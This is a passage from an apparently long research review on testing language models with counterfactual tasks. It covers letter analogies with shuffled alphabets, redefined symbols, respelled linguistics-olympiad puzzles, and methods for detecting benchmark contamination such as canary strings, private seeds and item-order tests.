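Wu and colleagues suspected that people would cope with changed rules if they had enough time, but they didn't test anyone. Human results do exist for letter puzzles, the subject of a long debate that began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In that paper, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with undergraduates on several kinds of analogy. In one puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, moving the last letter forward by one. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of letter puzzle.

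Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 was drawing on similar puzzles in its training data. In *Response* (2023), they used larger gaps between letters and a shuffled alphabet, which they printed in the prompt, and GPT-3 did poorly. Their alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n, so the usual rule of replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet changes b f z t to b f z n.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, ran a more systematic version. They made alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and others from non-letter symbols, then gave the analogy puzzles to 136 people and three GPT models. Across all alphabets, including the normal one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, but the models did worse as more letters were moved,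 and their scores dropped sharply on symbols.

GPT-4 correctly named the next letter in a shuffled alphabet at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time, so the models did not simply misunderstand the new order. Their mistakes also differed from people's. About 39% of human errors followed some other sensible rule, such as always changing the last letter to e, compared with 22% of GPT-4's errors and about 6% of GPT-3's.

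In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models were failing at counting. They argued that a solver has to work out the positions of two letters in a shuffled alphabet to see how they are related, and that language models are bad at this. They gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote code to look up each letter's position. This turns the puzzle above into one about numbers, in which 5 6 7 8 changes to 5 6 7 9.

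When GPT-4 could use code, it did about as well as people. In the published version of the paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) add two results. When they told the same system not to use code, it got 22.5% right, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4 at 21.7%, so the improvement came from the code rather than another feature of the system. They also asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were, using gaps of at most two places. It was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random within that range, although it may not have known the range.

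The puzzles are unlikely to have been in GPT-4's training data. In the 2024 version, Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a new alphabet and got nearly identical results. GPT-4 also usually explained its correct answers accurately. But judging by its errors, it solved only 70 of the 120 puzzles, and none of the 20 that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. In 16 of those 20, it followed a different but valid rule.

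Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the counting argument. They argued that a solver can see that n comes after t in the shuffled alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. The solver needs only the ideas of "next" and "previous", which the comprehension checks had shown GPT-4 could apply. They also objected that code turns the puzzle into a familiar number sequence, when the point of shuffling was to remove the familiar form. In the published version of their paper, Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them as old ones, and that GPT-4 found the recasting by itself.

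The two sides' measurements can both be right, because they tested different abilities. To name the letter after t, a model only has to find t in the list and copy the next letter. To solve the puzzle, it must first look at t and n and recognize that one follows the other. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at applying the relation but very poor at recognizing it, at least when it had to report the gap as a number. The comprehension check had covered only half of what the puzzle requires. Steady human scores don't resolve the disagreement either, because they show only that the two versions were equally hard for people, who can run a finger along the printed alphabet.

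Webb and colleagues therefore have the better explanation of why GPT-4 scored so low on the letter puzzles. But they have not shown that GPT-4's skill at analogy is general, because the code put each puzzle in a form that the model already handled well.

Lewis and Mitchell's strongest evidence comes from their second paper, which also tested three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing. The missing cell is normally the last one. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. In a separate check, GPT-4 located the empty cell in all nine possible positions, so failure to find it doesn't explain the drop. Letter counting doesn't explain it either, since the grids contain no letters. The result suggests that GPT-4 had learned to continue a grid from its beginning and was much worse at filling one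 in. However, when they replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so its method did not depend on the digits themselves.

Human performance varied too. People averaged 36% on letter puzzles with an added complication, such as a reversed or doubled sequence, while GPT-4 averaged 27%. Human scores also dropped substantially when the alphabet consisted of symbols.

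### Results on reasoning models

Little of the later work bears directly on this argument. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025) repeated the original study with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed its main effects on the digit grids, but kept the original rules. A survey of research on analogy, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), still relies on the 2024 scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to discuss letter puzzles, and those scores are too old to be evidence about current models.

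Other changed-rule tests do cover models trained to reason at length, and their results vary widely. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) used puzzles about patterns in a grid and found a small gap. When the range of possible values grew from 10 to 1,000, OpenAI's o1 fell from 88% to 86% and o3-mini from 87% to 81%. With about 100 puzzles per condition, either drop could be due to chance. The drops were larger on the arithmetic measure, from 80% to 68% for o1 and from 81% to 61% for o3-mini. However, using larger numbers is only a mild change because the rules stay the same.

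Models have more trouble when a familiar symbol gets a new meaning. In Boolean algebra, AB normally means "A and B", and A + B means "A or B". *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt redefined AB as A + B and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, this is A + B + A′ + B, which is always true. GPT and Gemini models both answered B, which is correct only under the usual definition.

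*Not What You Meant* (2026) measures this kind of reversion with better control over difficulty. It uses logic programs, in which the word "not" has several established meanings. Suppose a program has two rules: p holds if q does not, and q holds if p does not. A "credulous" reading counts p as true because one consistent way of filling in the facts makes it true, while a "sceptical" reading does not because another way makes it false. The prompt names the reading to use, and for some programs that reading gives the same answer as the model's default reading.

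Where the answers differed, accuracy fell to between 30% and 52%, a drop of up to about 50 points. These programs were no larger, and in a separate test of three open models, accuracy did not decline steadily as programs grew. Programs can be difficult for reasons other than size, but this is good evidence that the default meaning caused much of the difficulty. The largest drop was nearly as big as GPT-4's 60-point drop in base-9 addition three years earlier, though this task is far more technical.

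Evaluators can also test whether a model struggles with a rule because it is new or because it conflicts with one the model already learned. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes two ways of altering a programming language. One swaps the meanings of existing symbols, so that + subtracts and < means "greater than". The other gives the usual meanings to symbols that the language has never used. Both require the model to look up unfamiliar definitions, but only the swap contradicts what the model learned in training. A model that does well with new symbols but badly with swapped ones can learn a new rule but has trouble suppressing the old one. An earlier study, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), found that leading models performed much worse when symbols changed their meanings.

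Encodings allow the same comparison. A reversed Base64 table gives the standard 64 characters values that conflict with their usual ones, while a table of 64 Greek and Cyrillic letters uses characters that have no standard Base64 values. Linguistics puzzles with disguised spelling are more like the second table, because they replace familiar forms without changing the solution steps.

The gap now ranges from a few points on grid puzzles to about 50 on redefined negation, though these results come from different models as well as different tasks. The results so far suggest that models trained to reason handle unfamiliar values well, but do less well with rules that contradict a habit. Two-digit addition in base 9 is probably too easy to show any difference now, since GPT-4 already reached 88% in 2023 when given a few examples.

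Longer sums avoid this ceiling effect. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares base 7 with base 10 as the number of digits increases, with 50 problems per condition and 32 attempts per problem. Repeated attempts help distinguish slips from the lack of a procedure, which a single score combines. A model that solves a base-7 sum in 20 of 32 attempts has a workable procedure but makes slips, while a model that never solves it may have no procedure for sums of that length.

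## Unfamiliar languages in disguised spelling

Changing a rule can make a task harder as well as less familiar. Evaluators can instead keep every rule and change only the spelling, so the steps of the solution stay the same. Researchers have applied this method, called obfuscation, to puzzles from linguistics olympiads, contests in which school students work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated phrases.

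### How an olympiad puzzle works

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, reprint a puzzle about Pali, a dead language of Buddhist teachings, from the 2013 United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad (UKLO). Contestants get six translated expressions:

| English | Pali |
|---|---|
| The disciple asks. | upāsako pucchati |
| They ask the philosophers the meaning. | samane attham pucchanti |
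| The minister sits down. | mahāmatto nisīdati |
| They visit the minister. | mahāmattam upasamkamanti |
| the minister's world | loko mahāmattassa |
| The philosopher is enlightened. | samano tathāgato hoti |

One question asks for the Pali for "The minister asks the philosophers." A solver can find it like this:

1. The word for "minister" ends in -o when the minister does something (sits down) and in -am when someone does something to the minister (visits). Here the minister is asking, so the form is mahāmatto.
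2. The philosophers are the people being asked, as in the second example, so the form is samane.
3. "Ask" is pucchati for one person and pucchanti for several, so the form is pucchati.
4. The verb comes last, which gives mahāmatto samane pucchati.

Another question requires translating "They sit down." The examples contain this verb only as nisīdati, "sits down", but the change from pucchati to pucchanti shows how to make it plural. The answer is nisīdanti, which does not appear in the puzzle.

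### What models already know about rare languages

Linguistics olympiad organisers choose obscure languages so that no contestant has an unfair advantage. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (Majmudar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that UKLO's 235 published problems cover 206 languages, 186 of which appear in only one problem. But a language model may have seen some of these languages in training, even if they are new to British teenagers.

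*Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1, which solved 19 puzzles perfectly. Most involved well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish, and Majmudar and Filatova suspect that o1 simply translated from what it knew. Difficulty may explain part of this pattern, because 15 of the 19 came from the three easier levels. But o1 scored only 48% on a puzzle about Afrihili, an invented language with few published texts, while human contestants averaged 89%.

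Evaluators commonly run a no-context baseline, in which they remove the translated examples but still ask the questions. A model with no knowledge of the language should then do no better than guessing. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) ran this check on 45 puzzles from LingOly, an earlier benchmark based on UKLO, and discarded 22 as contaminated.

The baseline score without examples can also be close to zero. In *Linguini*, Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues (2024) collected 894 questions from the International Linguistics Olympiad, which uses harder puzzles. Claude 3 Opus, the best model they tested, answered 24% correctly with the examples and 1% without them. They conclude that the models had probably not seen the languages or the problems in training.

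A low no-context score rules out most memorized answers, but not partial knowledge of the language. A model may know too little of a language to translate unaided, yet still use what it knows once it has the examples. For instance, knowing that Turkish suffixes change their vowels would help with a Turkish puzzle but would not supply any vocabulary.

Majmudar and Filatova's 2026 study uses a finer check that removes only one example. In the Pali puzzle, deleting "The philosopher is enlightened" removes the only instance of hoti, which means "is". Two questions depend on that word. One asks for an English translation of a sentence containing hoti, and a solver could guess its meaning because the puzzle supplies the other words. The other asks for "The meaning of the world is god" in Pali. A solver who has never seen hoti cannot write it, so a model that does very probably knows some Pali or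 remembers the puzzle. Questions that ask for the unfamiliar language are therefore more useful for this check than questions that ask for English.

Majmudar and Filatova made such deletions in 53 puzzles and told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to write "N/A" wherever the examples were insufficient, but the models rarely did. On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well after a deletion as before it, even though Gemini had judged, when shown the answer key, that the deletion made the puzzle unsolvable. But a deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions, so an unchanged score for the whole puzzle may mean only that the model did equally well on the others.

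Some evaluators choose a language so rare that models are unlikely to have seen it in training. Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB) tests translation between English and Kalamang, which is almost absent from the web, according to *Cartridges* (2025). The prompt contains a Kalamang grammar book or long extracts from it, and the test also supplies 375 translated sentences. The test stays novel only while Kalamang stays out of training data, and *SIEVE* (2026) prints no sample questions, to avoid leaking them.

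A good MTOB score also doesn't show whether the model learned grammar from the book's explanations or pieced the answer together from the word list and the translated sentences. To find out, an evaluator has to supply these materials separately. Sánchez and colleagues did something similar for three languages in a 2024 study. The model got nothing right with a textbook alone, 1.7% with the puzzle's examples alone and 6.8% with both. All of the improvement came from one language, Apurinã, so the trial is too small to be conclusive.

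### Respelling a puzzle without breaking it

In the same 2024 study, Sánchez and colleagues made an early attempt at disguise. They took 16 problems on which Claude 3 Opus had done well and rewrote them in four other alphabets. The average score fell from 86% in Latin letters to 65% in Greek, 63% in Georgian, 56% in Cyrillic and 39% in Armenian.

They still concluded that the model relied mainly on the examples, partly because on 13 of the 16 problems it did at least as well in one of the new alphabets as in Latin letters. This standard is lenient because it counts the best of four attempts. But the averages overstate how much the new alphabets hurt performance, because the researchers had selected problems with high scores. Some of those scores were probably lucky, and the luck would not carry over to a second attempt.

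One puzzle was about Georgian. Claude scored 100% on it in Georgian letters, 80% in Latin letters, and 13% or less in Cyrillic, Greek and Armenian letters. Claude may well have recognized the language in its usual script, though one puzzle is weak evidence.

Replacing letters one at a time can also destroy information that a solver needs. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, avoided this by writing a separate set of replacement rules for each of 82 UKLO problems. Their example is the Turkish suffix that means "without", like "-less" in English. Its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word before it:

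| Last vowel | Suffix | Turkish example | Same word with its vowels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | evsiz (ev, "house") | ovsuz |
| o or u | -suz | sonsuz (son, "end") | sansız |
| a or ı | -sız | kansız (kan, "blood") | könsüz |
| ö or ü | -süz | gözsüz (göz, "eye") | gezsiz |

The two vowels in each pair have the same lip shape and a similar tongue position. The replacements in the last column move whole pairs: e and i become o and u, o and u become a and ı, a and ı become ö and ü, and ö and ü become e and i. The suffix vowel therefore still matches the vowel before it, and a solver can find the pattern in the same way. (A full respelling would change the consonants too.)

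If e became o but i became a, the words ev ("house") and iş ("work"), which take the same suffix, would turn into "ov" and "aş". The vowels o and a would then share a suffix although they belong to different pairs. A solver would have to learn the suffix for each vowel separately, and could not answer a question about a vowel missing from the examples. Keeping the pairs together leaves 24 arrangements instead of 40,320, but that is enough for a test.

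Khouja and colleagues also treated letter combinations such as "sh" as single units and kept loanwords that help solvers get started. In a puzzle about the language Taa, many contestants began by noticing that bòkòsè looks like "box". They also removed the names of the languages. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers, which is good evidence that the puzzles meet the equal-difficulty condition from the previous section.

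### Scores before and after respelling

Khouja and colleagues made up to six respellings of each problem. The originals and respellings together contained 6,995 sub-questions, each requiring an exact answer. The best scores were about 0.59 in the original spelling and 0.48 after respelling. GPT-5, which scored highest on the respelled puzzles, scored 0.81 at the easiest level and 0.31 at the hardest.

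They also took each model's lowest score across the respellings of each question. GPT-5 got only 0.29 on this measure, which they interpret as brittle reasoning. But the lowest of six scores will be below the average for any model that makes occasional mistakes. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt gets it right six times in a row only 26% of the time. Running a single spelling six times could show how much of the fall from 0.48 to 0.29 is ordinary inconsistency.

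The drops were much larger for some widely spoken languages, at 0.59 for Japanese and Finnish and 0.57 for Italian. At the two hardest levels, languages with more speakers generally had larger drops. We would expect this if respelling keeps the model from using its knowledge of the language. Part of the trend might instead arise because a model that already does badly on a rare language has a score that can't drop as far.

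A smaller experiment compared the no-context baseline in both spellings. Without the examples, GPT-4o scored 0.08 on the original puzzles and 0.02 on the respelled ones, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.05 and 0.03. Some of these successes were guesses on questions that asked for a digit, a single letter or a yes or no. With those questions excluded, GPT-4o scored 0.07 on the original puzzles and 0.01 on the respelled ones, and Llama scored 0.02 and 0.01. In the original spelling, GPT-4o correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples. Respelling removed almost all correct answers of this kind.

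UKLO's problems and solutions are online, so the models could also have memorized particular answers. To separate this from knowledge of the languages, Khouja and colleagues tested four models on five UKLO problems from 2025 that were not yet online:

| Model | Original spelling | Respelled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
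| o3-mini (high) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

All four models did worse after respelling, and memorized answers can't be the reason. With only five problems, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Memorized answers may still have contributed to the drop on the older problems.

Respelling hides a language only if the model can't undo it. Bafna and colleagues found that models couldn't reverse a similar disguise, but olympiad puzzles come with translations, which make reversing it easier. Suppose a respelled Italian puzzle translates "pivve" as "cat". A model that knows the Italian word "gatto" can work out that p stands for g, i for a, v for t and e for o, then use those letters to identify other words. The large drop for Italian suggests that 2025 models seldom managed this. Stronger models might, and the no-context baseline wouldn't reveal it, because that baseline also removes the translations.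 A simple check is to ask the model to name the respelled puzzle's language.

### Whether respelling itself makes a puzzle harder

Respelled words may be harder to work with even for a solver who knows nothing about the language. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people who spoke only English one of six fairly easy problems, half of them in the original spelling and half respelled. The average score was 21.7% on the original problems and 16.0% on the respelled ones.

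Khouja and colleagues estimated the drop at 5.8 points (p = 0.059) after adjusting for which problem each person got, but this estimate is uncertain. Their standard error implies a 95% range from no drop to almost 12 points, and the top of that range is about the size of the best models' overall drop. Only half the participants did better than random guessing, so the trial is weak evidence of how respelling affects people who can solve such puzzles.

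Khouja and colleagues report that reasoning models lost about as many points as people on these six problems, and that other models lost more. They put the loss for all the models together at 8.6 points in the main text but 12.8 in an appendix. Comparing points may also understate the people's loss, because their scores were low to begin with. People lost about a quarter of their original score, while the best models lost about a fifth of theirs on the full benchmark.

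People given the respelled text may have done worse because it discouraged them. They spent somewhat less time on the problem, though this difference could be due to chance. Knowing English may also have helped people solve a puzzle about Umbrian, an ancient language of Italy, in its original spelling. That puzzle included the Latin words populum and urbs, which resemble "population" and "urban". But leaving it out barely changed the overall results.

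A drop of five or six points is therefore weak evidence that a model was relying on its knowledge of a language. The drops of nearly 60 points for Japanese and Finnish are far too large to explain this way. An invented language would be a useful control. A model that has never seen it in either spelling can't rely on knowledge of it, so any drop would come from the respelling itself.

Khouja and colleagues also considered whether unusual letter sequences split into unhelpful tokens. They tested this on one model, Aya 23 35B, by making it read the unfamiliar language one letter at a time or with dashes between the letters:

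| How the model read the text | Original spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| Dashes between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| One letter per token | 0.053 | 0.035 |

Neither change improved the scores, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenization alone doesn't explain the drop. But the gap between spellings shrank from 0.037 to 0.006 with dashes and to 0.018 with single letters. A model that gets fewer than one answer in ten right is also a poor choice for this test. Choudhary and colleagues found that stronger models did better on puzzles when the text marked the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words, so how a model divides words seems to matter.

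### New puzzles from the 2026 olympiad

The models tested in LingOly-TOO date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models are much better at olympiad puzzles. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on the five individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which no model could have seen in training. Members of the olympiad's jury graded five of the systems by the standards they use for students. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 70.0, and would have placed fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

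New problems rule out memorized answers, but the models might still have known something about the languages. To check, Sánchez and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models got 73% to 94% right on facts about the languages and 38% to 75% when they had to pick out real words. Models that knew more tended to do better on the olympiad problems, but the correlation was weak (0.38) and might only mean that stronger models are better at both.

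They also removed the languages' names and background information from the problems and retested seven models. No model's score changed by a statistically significant amount. Averaged over the models, the score fell significantly for only one language, Yélî Dnye, by 5.8 points. Its name reveals part of an answer, because dnye means "language" and one question is about nkéli dnye, "English language".

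Sánchez and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge did not determine success. This is probably right for these five languages, which all have very little text online. The models did worst on Yélî Dnye, even though it is among the better documented of the five. But removing a language's name leaves its words in place, so a model could still identify it. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized real words 75% of the time. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell 3 points without the names, with a 95% range from a 15-point loss to a 10-point gain.

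The jury also graded the models' explanations of the rules, as it does for students, and noticed that models sometimes explained the same pattern differently in different parts of a problem. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini first explained incorrectly how certain words are formed, then gave the correct explanation when a later question asked about it directly. The prompts may have encouraged this by asking for a separate explanation each time. Still, the inconsistencies suggest that a model works question by question without one settled grammar, which graders could not detect from final answers alone.

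An evaluator could respell the 2026 problems, as Khouja and colleagues did with the unpublished ones from 2025. If Claude Opus 4.8 still reached a gold-medal score, memorized answers and familiar words would be unlikely explanations.

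## Checking whether test items were in the training data

Most encoded-text tests are on the web, where developers gather much of their training data, so a test's own strings and answers can leak into the training corpus. The type of task can also leak, if the corpus contains so many examples of it that the model has practised it. A newly written rot-13 message rules out leaked strings and answers, but a model can still decode it with letter swaps learned from other messages.

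Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that keeping a test private only prevents its items from leaking. The training corpus may still contain the documents the items were based on, the outcome a question asks the model to predict, or many problems with the same pattern. A model with web access may also look up the answers during the test. An evaluator who enciphers published news sentences is using source documents that the model may already know.

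Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score without the ability the test is meant to measure. By this standard, practice at rot-13 doesn't contaminate a test of rot-13, but it does contaminate a test of whether a model can apply any cipher rule it is given.

### Searching for shared word sequences

Anyone with access to the corpus can search it for runs of words that also occur in the test, such as any ten words in a row. This finds exact copies quickly but misses translations, thorough paraphrases, and copies encoded in rot-13 or Base64. In rot-13, for example, "planned from the beginning" becomes "cynaarq sebz gur ortvaavat", which has no word in common with the original. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which training on rephrased test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4.

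For known encodings, the evaluator can search for every encoded form of a test item, because a program can list them all, which is impossible for paraphrases. Each plaintext has 25 Caesar-shifted versions and three Base64 alignments (leaving out the characters at each end, which depend on the neighbouring text).

The significance of a match depends on which text was found. If only the plaintext appears, the model may know the sentence, which makes it easier to guess from a partial decoding. If only the encoded string appears, the page reveals very little about the answer. If a page contains both, the model could recall the answer from it without decoding the string.

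Researchers without access to the training data sometimes search the web instead. *AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, compares each of its 135 multiple-choice questions with the top ten search results. The median overlap was zero, and at most 12 questions passed a threshold of 0.3. But the questions had been rewritten to remove copied wording, so low overlap was expected and is weak evidence that models had not seen the originals.

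The same test includes 150 hacking challenges, 85 of which have official solutions online. Models generally did worse on those 85 than on the other 65. This is some evidence that they weren't relying on leaked solutions, though the two groups may differ in difficulty.

### Generating items from a private seed

Evaluators who can't see the training corpus can make sure it doesn't contain their test items by generating the items randomly. The program that generates them starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same items. They can publish the program and keep the seed private, or pick a new seed for every test.

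For long random strings, this protection doesn't depend on knowing when the model's training data ends. A corpus of 100 trillion characters contains at most 100 trillion of the roughly 2 × 10^28 possible 20-letter strings, so the chance that it contains a given random one is at most about 1 in 200 trillion. But there are only about 12 million five-letter strings, and many of them must appear somewhere on the web, though seldom next to their encoded forms.

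If the plaintexts are English sentences, the evaluator has to take them from text published after the training cutoff. Angulo and colleagues point out that developers report their own cutoffs and outsiders cannot verify them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded many of the random strings in *Base64Bench*. The model came out months before the test, so its success cannot have come from leaked answers.

The seed has to be hard to guess. Programmers often use 0 or 42, and anyone who runs the published program with the same seed will get the same items and may post them. A new seed also doesn't rule out that the model trained on other items from the same program.

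Testing a commercial model means sending it the questions, which its developer could then store. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a way to prevent this by running the model and the test inside protected hardware, where Google cannot see the prompts and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. This is most useful for tests that took months to write. For generated items, discarding the seed after one use is simpler.

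### Canary strings and masked text

A canary string is a unique marker that the makers of a test put in its files. Developers can leave any document with the marker out of their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model is able to reproduce it. A marker of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, so a model that reproduces it must have been trained on it.

The practice of marking test data with canary strings began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The LessWrong forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all picked up canary strings, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce them. It also reports that Google chooses not to filter by canary. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google looks for the text of the benchmark questions, which also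 catches copies without a marker.

A model that reproduces a canary has not necessarily seen the test. The BIG-bench canary appears in blog posts about evaluation, and many other benchmarks include it in their own canaries, so a model's ability to reproduce it doesn't show which document the model read. A model that can't reproduce the canary may still have seen test questions. Someone may have copied a few into a forum post without the canary, or the model may have seen the canary too few times to memorize it. Encoding a whole file also encodes its canary, so a filter that searches for the plain string will miss the file.

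Encrypting a published test keeps its items out of ordinary web crawls. It no longer protects them once someone posts a decrypted copy or a model can find both the encrypted file and its key online. The medical checklist in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) still lists encryption as a preventive measure.

Evaluators can also look for memorized test items directly. *DVBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that check chip designs, masks two passages in each of 60 task descriptions and asks four models to restore them. Recovery was consistently low across the 480 attempts. This makes word-for-word memorization of the descriptions unlikely, but a model may have memorized a text and still fail to reproduce it when prompted this way.

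For encoded items, the masked part should be random. A model that can decode Base64 might complete the second half of an encoded proverb because it knows the proverb. If it completes an encoded random string, the only reasonable explanation is that it has seen that string before.

### The order of the items

A model that trained on a test file may have memorized the order of its items. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. If the order of the items is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. The procedure is:

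1. Divide the file into about 50 blocks of consecutive items.
2. Compute the log probability that the model gives to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the block many times and average the log probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the result of step 2.
5. Test whether the differences are, on average, above zero.

A simpler version of the test shuffles the whole file and counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to a shuffled order than to the published one. But with 100 shuffles, its p-value can't fall below 1/101. Averaging over blocks avoids this limit.

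Oren and colleagues tested the method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The method detected all seven of the sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, it became reliable when a test set appeared around four times.

They then checked four public models of the time, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little sign of leaked test files. The clearest exception, which they call borderline, was a science test with a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral. They ran 28 such comparisons, not counting one composite benchmark, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time.

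The test needs the model's log probabilities for text that the user supplies, which most commercial services don't provide. It also misses paraphrases, single copies and items that leaked separately. To check an encoded-text benchmark, the evaluator would have to run the test on the file in the form that leaked, whether plain or encoded.

The method requires the test items to be in an arbitrary order, and in many cipher tests they aren't. If a file lists its items by shift, from rot-1 to rot-25, a model will probably find that order more likely than a shuffled one even if it has never seen the file. Oren and colleagues therefore recommend that test makers shuffle the items before publishing them. The method doesn't apply to a test that generates new items every time, because such a test has no fixed order.

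### Twins of an existing test

The methods described so far look for traces of the test in the model. A twin test instead measures whether a leak raised the score. The evaluator writes new items that no model can have seen but that otherwise match the old ones. A model that relied on leaked items should score lower on the new items than on the old ones.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modeled on GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Human writers produced the new problems with the same spread of solution steps and answer sizes as GSM8k. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems,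 so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k problems tended to have larger gaps between the two scores, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests partial memorization. But even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower on GSM1k and still solved over half of its problems.

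A model may show no gap because its developer kept GSM8k out of the training data, or because the model saw the items but could have solved them anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Small gaps are also hard to detect, since chance alone can produce a difference of about three points with test sets of this size and scores around 80%.

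Leaked test items don't always raise a model's score. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares training an open model with and without the test items that its developers had found in the training data. GSM8k had leaked completely, but removing it did not lower the GSM8k score. Some other scores did fall, but that doesn't prove that the model had memorized test answers. The developers also removed each benchmark's practice questions, including over 60,000 for one reading test, so the model may only have lost useful practice.

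Twin test sets are much easier to make for encoded text than for arithmetic word problems, because a generator with a new seed can match the old items in length, shift and letters without checks by human volunteers. Only tests with handwritten plaintexts, such as CipherBank's invented private records, need new writing. However, a twin set from the same program can't show whether a model was trained on similar items, because that training would help equally on both sets.

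### Models with an open training corpus

When the training corpus is public, researchers can look for reworded copies of test items that a word search misses. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, although the model's developers had tried hard to remove them. In controlled experiments, training on these copies raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat.

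Training on the duplicates also raised accuracy on other items from the same benchmark that the model had not seen, even in reworded form. A model that trains on enough items from a test also learns how to do that kind of test, so the difference between leaked items and a leaked type of task is partly one of degree.

Three other studies from 2026 measure memorization by comparison, and their designs suit encoded text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model correctly completes a text it hasn't seen. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text.

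| Length of the continuation | Reproduced exactly, training passages | Rate for control passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For short continuations, the model reached about a quarter of its apparent memorization rate (1.84 / 7.54) on text it had never seen. The rate for long continuations is based on a single control passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

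The method also gives a p-value for a single passage. If N is the number of controls and m is the number to which the model gives at least as high a probability as it gives the suspect passage, then

p = (1 + m) / (N + 1).

With 5,000 controls, the smallest possible value is 1 in 5,001. A low value supports a claim of memorization, but a high value doesn't rule it out. An evaluator who suspects that a model has memorized a published set of Base64 strings could use controls made by encoding new text of the same kind. Without such controls, a model that can decode Base64 might seem to have memorized the strings, because it can predict encoded English from its knowledge of English.

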